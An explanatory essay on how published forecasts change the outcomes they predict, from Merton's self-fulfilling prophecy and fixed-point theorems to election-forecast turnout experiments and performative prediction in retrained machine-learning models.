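# How forecasts of policy consequences change the decisions and outcomes they predict

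## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

Governments commission forecasts of what their policies will do, such as how many jobs a tax cut will add or how much time a new road will save. People who read these forecasts act on them, and their actions are often part of what was forecast. Researchers call a forecast *performative* when its publication affects the outcome it predicts. Publication here includes showing the forecast to a single committee. A *self-fulfilling* forecast helps bring about what it predicts, and a *self-defeating* forecast helps prevent it.

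Suppose a city's police chiefs are deciding whether to add patrols in one district. An analyst gives them a conditional forecast for each option, meaning a forecast of what will happen if they choose it. The analyst predicts 100 recorded offences next month with the present patrols and 70 with extra patrols. The chiefs send the extra patrols, and the district records 85 offences that month.

Nobody can test the analyst's forecast of 100 offences without extra patrols, because that month never happened. The forecast of 70 with extra patrols was below the 85 recorded, but comparing those two numbers does not show why. The analyst may have overestimated the effect of patrols. Crime may also have fallen as far as the analyst expected, while the additional officers recorded 15 offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Or offenders in the next district may have heard where the officers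 were going and moved the other way.

The numbers are invented, but many US cities have adopted software since 2011 that forecasts where and when crime will be high. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes the standard complaint about it. The software marks an area, the department sends more officers there, and the officers record more crime than they otherwise would have. The records then appear to confirm the forecast, even if the amount of crime in the area has not changed.

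### From Morgenstern to Buck

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann, argued that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure." *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014) recounts how he used a stay at Harvard to write a book attacking economic forecasting, including Harvard's own forecasting service. Morgenstern also argued that an economy is too complex to show the regular patterns forecasters were looking for, but his point about reactions would hold even if those patterns existed. He illustrated it with Sherlock Holmes pursuing Professor Moriarty. Each man guesses what the other will do, knows that the other is guessing too, and revises his guess. Morgenstern thought the problem gets worse with more than two people.

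A forecaster who tries to allow for the reaction to a forecast faces the same regress. Suppose the forecaster publishes a price, traders react, and the actual price turns out different. Next time the forecaster works out the reaction in advance and publishes a corrected price, but traders react to that price too, and so on without end. *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani to one of their critics, identifies this regress as the original reason for thinking that correct public forecasts of social events might be impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani did not accept that conclusion, having shown in 1954 that under a fairly mild condition at least one forecast stays correct after it is published.

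A simpler reason to doubt Morgenstern's "any" is that some widely accepted forecasts set off the reactions that make them come true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton called these self-fulfilling prophecies and illustrated them with a parable about a bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is solvent, with much of its money in liquid form. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the withdrawals have ruined the bank.

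Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a *false* belief about a situation that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the belief true. The initial falsehood mattered to him because the outcome conceals it. In his bank parable, the prophet can point to the closed bank as proof of having been right all along. Merton's main concern was racial discrimination, where the same process had worse consequences. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers were strikebreakers. Exclusion from the unions, and from a large range of jobs, left many of those workers with little except strikebreaking to live on, which seemed to confirm the unionists' belief. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from the industries whose unions had begun to admit Black workers. Other changes in those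 decades may have contributed to this before-and-after difference, but it is more evidence than he had for the bank parable.

Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy is too narrow for policy forecasts. It leaves out self-defeating forecasts, which Merton called "suicidal" prophecies in a footnote. It also leaves out forecasts that were right to begin with. If an analyst correctly predicts that a weak bank will fail within the year, and depositors who read this withdraw so much money that it fails within days, the forecast was never false, but it changed when the bank failed and who lost money.

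The philosopher Roger Buck proposed a broader definition in 1963. As Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, sets it out, a prediction is "reflexive" (Buck's word) if it meets four conditions:

1. Its truth or falsity would have been different if its publicity had been different.
2. That publicity was causally necessary for the people involved to hold the beliefs that moved them.
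3. They believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they known of it.
4. Something about the publicity or its effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected.

In Buck's example, an agricultural economist forecasts a wheat glut and a sharp fall in price. So many growers believe the forecast and put their land to other uses that the glut never comes, and the price perhaps even rises a little. The forecast would have been true if the economist had kept quiet, which is the reverse of Merton's bank example.

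Buck's approach suits policy better because it compares what happened with what would have happened had the forecast stayed private. That comparison covers both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts, and it does not require an initial mistake. But the fourth condition fits policy poorly, because a finance minister has to worry about routine effects as much as surprising ones. It would exclude a central bank's inflation forecast that moves wage bargaining every quarter, since everyone expects it to. Buck and the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, who praised the contrast between normal and perturbed conditions in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963), were concerned with testing scientific theories, where a self-fulfilling prediction gives a theory spurious confirmation and a self-defeating one gives it spurious disconfirmation.

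The first condition is too strict as well, since it requires the forecast to flip between true and false. Harel notes that a later philosopher, Matthew Kopec, also allowed a weaker version in which making the forecast public only has to change the probability of the event. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) require only a causal effect, calling a prediction performative if it influences its own target. The definition at the start of this section uses the term in the same sense.

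Harel objects that nobody can observe the month in which the forecast stayed private, so a definition that depends on that month gives scientists nothing to measure. Harel proposes instead to compare one theory's forecasts of the same quantity at two times, to see whether they came true before people believed them and failed afterwards. This is a useful check, but it does not avoid the problem as fully as it seems to. A theory of wheat prices that worked last year may fail this year because of a drought. Harel also requires that people's reaction be sufficient to cause the failure, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that without asking what would have happened otherwise.

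### Probability forecasts and calibration

Careful forecasters seldom say that something will certainly happen. They usually make a *probability forecast*, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. One dry day does not refute that forecast, but a long run of forecasts can show whether the forecaster is *calibrated*. A calibrated forecaster sees rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance, about 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and so on.

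Calibration is a modest achievement even for rain forecasts. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Where forecasts affect outcomes, calibration may not indicate usefulness at all. Suppose a respected agency announces a 90% chance of failure for each of ten solvent banks, and depositors respond with runs that close nine of them. The agency is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts destroyed nine banks. Now suppose it gives each of ten towns an 80% chance of flood damage, all ten build walls in time, and only two suffer damage. The agency looks badly calibrated, even though it gave the towns the warning they needed.

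### MacKenzie's distinctions

Merton's idea has been reinvented several times. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and the sociologist Barry Barnes's "bootstrapped induction" among the reinventions. The word *performative* has a separate origin. Ortmann, in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, traces it to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances that perform an action, such as "I do" at a wedding or "I bet you sixpence". Forecasts are performative only in a looser sense. Saying "I bet" makes a bet by convention, but saying "inflation will reach 4%" changes inflation only if people hear it and act differently. *The modes of performativity*, by Unal, Polillo and colleagues (2025), found 6,741 publications that use the word, in fields from geography to gender studies.

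The version of performativity most useful for forecasts comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who in 2006 classified the ways economics can affect the economy. In his definitions, which Ortmann quotes, performativity is *generic* when people in the economy, or its regulators, use some piece of economics, and *effective* when that use affects economic processes. It is *Barnesian*, after Barry Barnes, when the use makes those processes more like the economists' depiction of them. MacKenzie called the opposite case, where use makes the economy less like the depiction, *counterperformativity*.

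The standard example of the Barnesian kind is the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell a share later at a price fixed now. (Merton here is the economist Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son.) MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, studied the history of the Chicago Board Options Exchange. They concluded that the theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it for arbitrage, not because it discovered a pattern already in the prices. Traders bought options priced below the formula's value and sold those priced above it, which pulls market prices towards the formula. The paper adds that performativity has limits.

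In policy, a ministry may cite a forecast in every speech and still do what it was going to do anyway, in which case the scheme counts the use as only generic. If the forecast changes the decision, the use is effective. The forecast is then self-fulfilling if the decision moves the outcome towards it, and self-defeating if the decision moves the outcome away. Ortmann objects that the line between generic and effective use is blurred, because traders are part of the market, so a trader who adopts a new model has already changed the market a little. That seems right for option traders. It matters less when a ministry uses a forecast of unemployment, because adopting the forecast is much further removed from any change in unemployment.

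### Three routes from a preview to its outcome

A *preview* is a forecast or simulation of an option's consequences that someone sees before choosing. It may be a one-page estimate, a map or an AI simulation. A preview can affect the outcome in three ways, and each makes the simple check unreliable for a different reason.

A forecast can change which option the chooser takes. A driver whose phone shows 35 minutes by the bridge and 50 by the ring road takes the bridge, and never learns whether 50 was right. Only the person choosing has to react to the forecast for this to happen. Forecasts also affect choices in public offices, on a larger scale. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) describes a prosecutor's office that uses a machine-learning score to decide which cases come first. The score is meant to estimate how viable a case is, but it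 also affects which witnesses the office interviews and which evidence it analyses, and a case that nobody works on is likely to become weak.

A forecast can change how other people respond to the chosen option. If thousands of phones show a bridge as clear, drivers fill it, and a trip forecast to take 35 minutes takes 60. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give traffic as an example of a self-defeating forecast and video recommendation as an example of a self-fulfilling one. A platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which leads the visitor to click on it. An epidemic forecast can change both the government's decision and the public's response, if the government closes schools and people have already begun to stay at home.

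Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported the best-known experiment on this second route in 1968, and *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* uses it as its main example. The researchers gave all the children at an elementary school an intelligence test and told the teachers that it could identify those about to "bloom" intellectually. They then named about 20% of the children, whom they had in fact chosen at random. Eight months later, the named children had gained more IQ points than the others. Because the names were random, any success the forecast had must have come from its effects. The suggested explanation is that the teachers treated the named children differently in their manner, assignments and feedback.

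Finally, a forecast can change how people judge the outcome. The same paper imagines a teacher who expects a pupil to do well, teaches exactly as before, and then marks the pupil's essay more generously. The forecast of success comes true even though the pupil has done nothing different. The teacher would have had little room to do this if the forecast had been that the pupil would get at least 40 of 50 multiple-choice questions right.

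That teacher still means to apply the old standard, and a colleague marking the essay blind could expose the error. A preview can also change the standard itself, in which case a second marker doesn't help. For example, a family choosing between a flat near work and a house in the country has always cared most about a short commute. They watch a video tour of the house that lingers on the garden, and afterwards they care most about the garden. They buy the house, and a year later they are happy with it, as the agent said they would be. They chose well by their current values but badly by the values they held before the tour, and a satisfaction survey would judge the choice only by their current values.

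## When a published forecast can still come true

In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately the political scientist and economist Herbert Simon, found a way to avoid Morgenstern's regress, in which the forecaster seems always to be catching up with the audience's reaction. The forecaster only needs to find one forecast that will be right after people have reacted to it, and publish that one at the start. Grunberg and Modigliani worked this out for the price of a commodity whose suppliers read the forecast, and Simon for voters who read election forecasts.

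### The 1954 theorem

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps secret and which therefore changes nothing, from a public one. Write p for the published forecast and R(p) for the outcome that follows once people have read it. R is called the *response function*. If the forecast is a probability or a share of the vote, both numbers lie between 0 and 1. A forecast p* is still correct after publication if

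R(p*) = p*

Mathematicians call such a p* a *fixed point* of R.

The theorem requires R to be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. When the forecast is 0, the gap between outcome and forecast, R(p) − p, is zero or positive, because the outcome cannot be lower than 0. When the forecast is 1, the gap is zero or negative, because the outcome cannot be higher than 1. The gap changes without jumping as the forecast moves from 0 to 1, so it must equal zero somewhere, and there the forecast equals the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same argument by pointing out that nobody can draw a line from the left side of a square to the right side without either lifting the pencil or touching the diagonal.

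Suppose 52% of voters would choose candidate A if nobody published a forecast, but some voters like to help whoever is behind. A loses a fifth of a percentage point for each point the forecast puts A above 50%. A forecast of 52% is then slightly wrong, because it produces a result of 51.6%, while a forecast of 51.67% comes true.

In this example, a forecaster who kept correcting the forecast would soon reach the right number. Roger Buck thought the theorem depended on repeated correction working this way. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani replied that he had misunderstood it. Suppose the underdog effect is much stronger, so that A loses 1.5 points for each point the forecast puts it above 50% and gains 1.5 for each point below. Publishing 52% now brings 49%, publishing 49% brings 53.5%, and each further correction misses by more, but a forecast of 50.8% would still come true.

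The forecaster still has to find that number, though, and the proof gives no method for doing so. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions". Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this assumes the forecaster knows R, which depends on how far people believe the forecast. A price forecast that suppliers fully believe has a different fixed point from one they half believe. In 1964 the economist Kurt Rothschild extended the model to farm prices that depend on last season's expectations, and found that with an imperfect public forecast the price never reached equilibrium. Palacio-Vera seems right that this is a serious gap, because a ministry that can estimate the effect of a tax cut may not know how many people trust its estimates.

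### A bank with three correct forecasts

The theorem also leaves open how many correct forecasts there are. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. Depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes p, the chance of a run becomes

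R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero only when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are correct. Publishing 30% reassures some depositors, and the chance of a run is then about 25%. Publishing 75% alarms some, and the chance is then about 77%.

Suppose the newspaper covers a large batch of similar banks each year, and each year's forecast is the share of the previous year's banks that suffered runs. If the first forecast is 55%, the forecast falls to 22% after ten years and ends up at 10%. If the first forecast is 65%, it rises to 83% after ten years and ends up at 90%. The forecast stays at 60% only if it starts at exactly 60%.

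The slope of R explains this. Near 10% the slope is 0.4, so a forecast one point away from 10% produces an outcome 0.4 points away, and the next year's forecast is closer. Near 90% the slope is 0.64, so errors also shrink, but more slowly. Near 60% the slope is 1.225, so a one-point error grows to 1.225 points the next year and keeps growing. Forecasters who learn from past data, as machine-learning models do, will therefore tend to miss the correct forecast at 60%, and where they end up depends on where they started.

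If one newspaper has settled at 10% and another at 90%, ten of every hundred banks suffer runs in the first newspaper's town and ninety in the second's. Both newspapers are perfectly calibrated, but the second town has eighty more runs per hundred banks. Choosing between correct forecasts therefore means choosing how many banks suffer runs. An editor who understood this couldn't defend publishing 90% on the grounds that it was accurate, since 10% would have been just as accurate. Rewarding the editor for accuracy wouldn't help either, because the usual accuracy scores rate these two forecasts equally, and in other cases they favour whichever correct forecast is closer to certainty, whether the outcome is good or bad.

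Oesterheld and colleagues give a condition that rules out this choice. If the absolute slope of R always stays below some fixed number smaller than 1, there is exactly one correct forecast. That means adding ten points to the published chance must always move the real chance, up or down, by clearly less than ten points. They suggest using a system that reports a fixed point only when it is the only one and is desirable. This is sensible advice, but following it again requires knowing a good deal about R.

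A correct forecast can also be useless. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasts can match outcomes under very demanding tests while explaining none of the variation in those outcomes. In the simplest case, people are so suggestible that an event happens with whatever probability the forecaster announces, so every forecast is correct. A forecaster who always says 50% is then right but tells people nothing, even though announcing 0% or 100% would also have been right and would have removed all the uncertainty.

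### When the response jumps

Many institutions change what they do when a forecast crosses a threshold, which makes R discontinuous. Suppose a water company bans garden hoses whenever the published chance of a summer shortage is 50% or more, and the ban cuts the actual chance from 80% to 10%. Any forecast below 50% is then too low because it triggers no ban, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high because it triggers one. No published forecast can be right, even if the forecaster knows exactly how the company and the reservoirs behave.

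Only a downward jump in R can leave the forecaster with no correct number. Suppose all depositors withdraw their money once the forecast of a run reaches 50%, and none do otherwise. R jumps here too, but upward, and forecasts of 0% and 100% are both correct. Downward jumps are awkward for public policy because agencies publish many warnings so that somebody will prevent what they warn about.

Perdomo offers a partial remedy, randomising the forecast. If the forecaster publishes 49% in 57% of summers and 51% in the rest, the average forecast and the average frequency of shortages are both about 50%. Perdomo shows that forecasters can learn to match outcomes on average in this way, however badly R jumps. But shortages still follow 80% of the forecasts of 49%, so a gardener relying on one would be badly misled. The company would do better to change its rule. If it tightened restrictions gradually,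 so that the chance of a shortage fell steadily from 80% to 10% as the forecast rose from 40% to 60%, R would be continuous and a forecast of about 49% would come true.

In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a general model of markets under uncertainty. Jordan found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

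A more basic objection to Simon's own example is that a vote is a choice between separate options. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, the cosmologist John Barrow argued that the fixed-point theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Barrow is strictly right, but if a million voters each change their minds at a slightly different forecast, the result moves by a millionth at a time, which is too little to show in a forecast rounded to the nearest tenth of a percent. The objection matters much more for a committee of five, where one member changing sides moves the vote by 20 points.

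Even contrary people can be predictable in large numbers. Palacio-Vera models a crowd that contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same as others. Drivers avoiding a busy road are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If all the drivers are hermits with somewhat different tolerances for traffic, a higher forecast of traffic steadily reduces the traffic. R therefore falls steadily and crosses the diagonal exactly once, so there is one correct forecast. In the model, the forecaster doesn't need to know how far the drivers believe the forecast, because the drivers learn from their mistakes and traffic settles at the same level either way. But among trackers, the outcome depends on whether people believe the forecaster.

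### One person who does the opposite

When a forecast concerns many people, their separate reactions can average out into a gradual response, but one person's response can switch abruptly. Suppose a forecaster tells a minister which of two bills she will sign, and the minister, who dislikes being predictable, always signs the other one. Whichever bill the forecaster names, the forecast will be wrong. Announcing a probability helps only if the minister cooperates, for example by tossing a coin when she hears "50%".

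In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that people might defeat a prediction even if the forecaster sealed it in an envelope. He reasoned that someone with the same data, knowledge of the laws of behaviour and computing power as the forecaster could work out the prediction and do the opposite. Scriven concluded that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle.

The philosophers David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed, without proving it, that the predictor and the chooser can both have enough time to finish their calculations. The predictor must work through the chooser's calculations to finish the prediction, and the chooser must work through the predictor's, so the more one calculates, the more time the other needs. For any particular chooser there may be a predictor with enough time, and vice versa, but it doesn't follow that both can have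 enough time at once. Similarly, when two children compete to name the bigger number, each can beat any number the other has named, but they can't both win.

This reply works against Scriven's sealed envelope, but it doesn't help a forecaster who announces the prediction. The minister who hears the forecast can defy it without any calculation by doing the opposite of what it predicts. A very simple machine with no free will could do the same. An engineer could wire a lamp to a predictor's switch so that the lamp lights when the predictor selects "dark" and stays dark when the predictor selects "lit".

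Later philosophers called this the paradox of predictability, since it seems odd that a perfect predictor could fail to predict a fully determined machine. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued in 2010 that determinism guarantees predictability only for an observer outside the universe. A predictor inside it is one of the causes of what happens, so it may have no correct prediction to announce. That seems to resolve the paradox. Someone watching the engineer's lamp through a window could predict it perfectly, as long as they did nothing to affect it.

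Few ministers are as perverse as the one in this example, but the water company responds to forecasts in the same way without wanting to embarrass anyone. When it hears that a shortage is likely, it takes steps that make one unlikely.

### Do election forecasts change elections?

Simon considered two reactions among voters. In a *bandwagon effect*, people switch to the candidate the forecast shows ahead, and in an *underdog effect*, they switch to the one behind. Much of the recent argument is about a third reaction, staying home because the result looks settled.

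Westwood, Messing and Lelkes ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Projecting Confidence* (2020). They suspected that forecasts had become more influential when news sites began to publish each candidate's chance of winning instead of an expected share of the vote. A small lead in votes can translate into a large lead in the chance of winning. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives the example of a candidate polling at 52% with a margin of error of four points. Reporters used to call that a dead heat, but it amounts to an 84% chance of winning the most votes.

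In the first experiment, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race. The researchers randomly showed them one candidate's expected vote share, chance of winning, or both. People who read that the candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5% on average. Those who read the equivalent forecast, an 87% chance of winning, expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. About 9% of those who saw only a chance of winning gave nearly the same number as their estimate of the vote share, so they had probably confused the two. But about 93% of people said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw.

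The second experiment charged people to vote instead of relying on what they said they would do. The researchers gave 1,171 people $15 each and put them on one of two teams for five rounds. In each round, a player could pay $1 to vote, which the instructions said would raise the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding, they saw a vote share and a chance of winning, both of which the researchers had drawn at random. When the chance of winning was 20 points above or below 50%, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). When it was 40 points above or below, voting fell by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The vote share had no detectable effect, though it varied much less, between 40% and 60%.

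Because the game assigned forecasts at random, it is good evidence that a lopsided probability can discourage people from paying to vote. It is weaker evidence that such forecasts change who wins. Westwood and colleagues note that Hillary Clinton lost Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than one point each in 2016, after forecasters gave her a 70% to 99% chance of winning the presidency. If 3.4% of the leader's supporters stayed at home in an evenly divided state and everybody else voted, the leader would lose by about 1.7 points. But in the game, players on the team likely to lose also stopped voting, and the researchers found no difference between the two sides. If both sides stay at home at the same rate, turnout falls but the forecast winner still wins.

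The argument about 2016 therefore depends on some other reason for Democrats to have reacted more, and the paper offers two. The websites that published probabilities had mostly left-leaning audiences, and in the first experiment people's certainty rose more when the candidate they agreed with was ahead. Both reasons are plausible, but neither shows that more Democrats than Republicans stayed at home.

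The paper caused a dispute before the journal published it. Gelman (2020) reviewed the objections in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*. Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, said that the paper shouldn't have appeared because its subjects were underconfident when they saw probabilities. Gelman could find no evidence of this, but people who read that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning put the chance at only 70% on average. They also overestimated the margin, expecting a landslide. It is hard to say which mistake would matter more on election day.

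Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, raised a more serious objection. They too found that people form more extreme beliefs from probabilities than from margins. But when they combined their four studies that asked about voting, with 854 people in all, they found no significant effect on intentions to vote (p = 0.13). Urminsky added that the two formats mislead people most when one side is far ahead, which is when a few missing voters matter least. *Projecting Confidence* answered that nearly everyone says they will vote, so a survey would miss the effect. Gelman thought Urminsky and Shen's result was too noisy to settle anything, and was left unsure whether forecasts could swing an election. That still seems the right conclusion. Below the post, a reader suggested that forecasters should allow for the effect of their own forecasts. Another replied that there might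 then be several valid forecasts, which is the problem the newspaper had with its bank.

In a later study, *Swaying the Public*, Yang, Cai and colleagues built a website that forecast the 2022 elections for US state governors. They followed people in 15 states before and after the vote, starting with 1,327 participants, of whom 1,020 viewed a forecast for their own state before polls closed. The researchers found only slight effects on people's intentions to take part in elections. They didn't ask about those intentions until people had seen a forecast, so they couldn't measure how much the first viewing had changed those intentions.

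The participants' written answers are more informative about Simon's question, because their reactions pointed in opposite directions. About 9% said that seeing their candidate ahead might discourage voting, and 7% said it might encourage it. For a candidate who was behind, 6% said the forecast might discourage voting and 9% said it might encourage it. Another 29% said that they would vote regardless or that other things decided whether they voted. If people behave as they wrote, much of the effect cancels out, R is fairly flat, and a forecaster who ignored the audience's reaction would seldom be far wrong. But Yang and colleagues also found that one chart of the forecast left people 0.78 points more willing to vote, on a seven-point scale, than another chart of the same forecast.

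The strongest evidence from real ballots concerns exit polls. Westwood and colleagues cite a 2015 study of French overseas territories, where turnout was about 12 percentage points lower when people still voted after the exit polls for mainland France had come out. Exit polls reveal much more about the result than forecasts usually do, so this is closer to an upper limit than to a typical effect of a forecast.

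Voters now also see probabilities of winning on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a candidate wins. The price of a contract serves as a running estimate of the candidate's chances. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that trading was growing very fast and that officials worried long odds could discourage people from voting. These odds are expressed as probabilities, the format that reduced voting in the $1 game. They also respond to other forecasts. On election night in 2018, an error in how FiveThirtyEight's live model handled partial counts briefly put the Republicans' chance of keeping the House of Representatives at 60%. Their odds on PredictIt, a betting site, also rose above 50%, and US government bond yields rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points.

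## Models retrained on the outcomes they caused

The newspaper that forecast bank runs published a single number for all its banks each year. Many institutions instead use a statistical model that makes a separate prediction for each person, such as a loan applicant or a school pupil, and they refit the model to newer data every year or so. Some of that data records outcomes that the previous model's predictions helped cause. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant has a high risk of default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the applicant then defaults, the bank includes that default in the data it uses to fit the next model.

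Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out a theory of such models in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*. Machine-learning theory usually assumes that a model doesn't affect the data it predicts. The researchers dropped that assumption, kept most of the others, and asked when repeated retraining settles on one model and whether that model performs well.

### The distribution map

A model's parameters, written together as θ, are the numbers that training adjusts so that the model fits past data. The *distribution map* D gives the population of cases, D(θ), that an institution will see if it uses the model with parameters θ. For a bank, D(θ) covers applicants' incomes and debts and whether they repay. D extends the response function R, which turned one published number into one outcome. D also accounts for people changing the facts about themselves that the model uses, as when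 applicants close credit lines to look safer.

A loss ℓ measures how bad a prediction is for one case z. A common choice is the squared error, the square of the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

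Because θ appears twice, changing the model changes both the predictions and the cases on which they are scored.

In the basic version of the theory, the data depend only on the current model, so using the same model again always produces the same data. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that this assumes people have finished reacting. Drivers may adjust to a navigation system within hours, but loan applicants may need years to learn how a lending model works. The survey also describes versions in which the data depend on the past as well.

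### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the theory with a biased coin, but the same example can be set on a video platform where half the visitors are teenagers and half are adults. Without the model's influence, 70% of the teenagers and 30% of the adults would watch a certain clip. The platform displays the clip more prominently to visitors who the model predicts will watch it. For each percentage point the prediction is above or below 50%, the share who watch rises or falls by a quarter of a point.

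A model trained on the old data predicts that 70% of teenagers and 30% of adults will watch. Once the platform uses it, 75% and 25% do. The platform retrains the model, which now predicts 75% and 25%, and the outcomes move to 76.25% and 23.75%. With further retraining, the predictions settle at about 76.7% and 23.3%, where they match the outcomes. This model is *performatively stable*, meaning that it is the best fit to the data its use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the platform never collects data that would lead it to change the model.

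But the platform could get a better score by predicting 90% for teenagers and 10% for adults. Then 80% of teenagers and 20% of adults would watch, so every prediction would be ten percentage points too extreme. The average squared error would still fall, from 0.179 to 0.170, because the visitors would be easier to predict. The model with the lowest performative risk is called *performatively optimal*.

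In general, let μ be the distance between the uninfluenced rates and 50% (here 0.2), and let ε be the strength of the reaction (here 0.25). The stable model's predictions are μ/(1 − ε) away from 50%, and the optimal model's are μ/(1 − 2ε) away. The two models agree only if nobody reacts (ε = 0).

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the gap by splitting the performative risk in two. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement, then

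PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

where Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of model θ on the data that model φ produced. That term measures *learning*, or how well the replacement fits the world as it is. The term in brackets measures *steering*, or how much the replacement's loss changes because the world changes in response to it. On the stable model's data, the bolder video model has an error of 0.197, which is worse than the stable model's 0.179. Steering then lowers its error by 0.027, to 0.170.

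An engineer who tested the bolder model on past data would see only the 0.197 and reject it. But a platform that tested models on live visitors could end up choosing it, even if nobody there meant to push teenagers towards the clip. For the same reason, stability is much easier to check than optimality. An institution can check stability by refitting its model to current data and seeing whether the model changes. To confirm that the model is optimal, the institution would have to know how every alternative would have performed in use.

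### When retraining settles down

The central theorem of the 2020 paper gives a condition under which retraining always converges to a single stable model:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map, the most the data distribution can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The paper measures this shift by the earth mover's distance. If each distribution were a heap of sand, this distance would be the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times the distance it travels.

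The other two quantities describe the loss, which for a fixed set of data can be pictured as a bowl with the best parameters at the bottom. The *strong convexity* γ is the bowl's minimum curvature, so when γ is large, the loss rises quickly as the parameters move away from the best ones. The *smoothness* β limits how much the bowl's slope can change when the data or the parameters change slightly. When β is large, a slight change in the data can change the slope sharply.

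When the data move, the best parameters move at most β/γ times as far. So if the institution changes its parameters by one unit, the data move by at most ε, and the best parameters for the new data move by at most εβ/γ. If this number is below 1, each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable one. At 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size. In the video example, each round leaves a quarter of the distance, so the prediction for teenagers starts 6.7 points from its stable value and is 1.7 points away after one round and 0.4 after two. The theorem extends to many parameters the rule that a response function with a slope safely below 1 has only one correct forecast.

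Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is not met. If the data are too sensitive to the model, each new model can provoke a reaction at least as large as the change that caused it. If the loss function is not smooth, a small change in the data can greatly change which model is best.

The need for strong convexity is more surprising. Without it, retraining can flip between two models forever, however weakly the data respond. In the paper's counterexample, the model has one parameter between −1 and 1, and the loss is linear instead of bowl-shaped, so the best parameter is always at one end of the range. Using 1 makes the average outcome slightly positive, which makes −1 the best choice, and using −1 makes the average slightly negative, which makes 1 the best choice. An institution that makes all-or-nothing choices may therefore never settle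 on one, even if people barely react to it.

The 2020 paper shows that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how much the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. An institution that retrains until its model stops changing therefore ends up with a nearly optimal model if people react weakly to it, but may end up with a much worse one if they react strongly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that stable models can be far from optimal, and gives conditions under which an institution can minimise performative risk directly.

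### An intensive-care ward

Suppose an intensive-care ward gives extra care to every patient whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. Suppose also that the patients are all alike, and that 90% of them die without extra care and 20% die with it.

In the year before the ward adopts a model, nobody gets extra care and 90% die. A model trained on that year predicts 90%, so everyone gets extra care and 20% die. The ward retrains the model, which now predicts 20%, so nobody gets extra care and 90% die again. The 2020 paper has a similar abstract example, in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Squared error meets the theorem's conditions on the loss, but the sensitivity is unbounded because a tiny change in a forecast near 70% can change mortality by 70 points.

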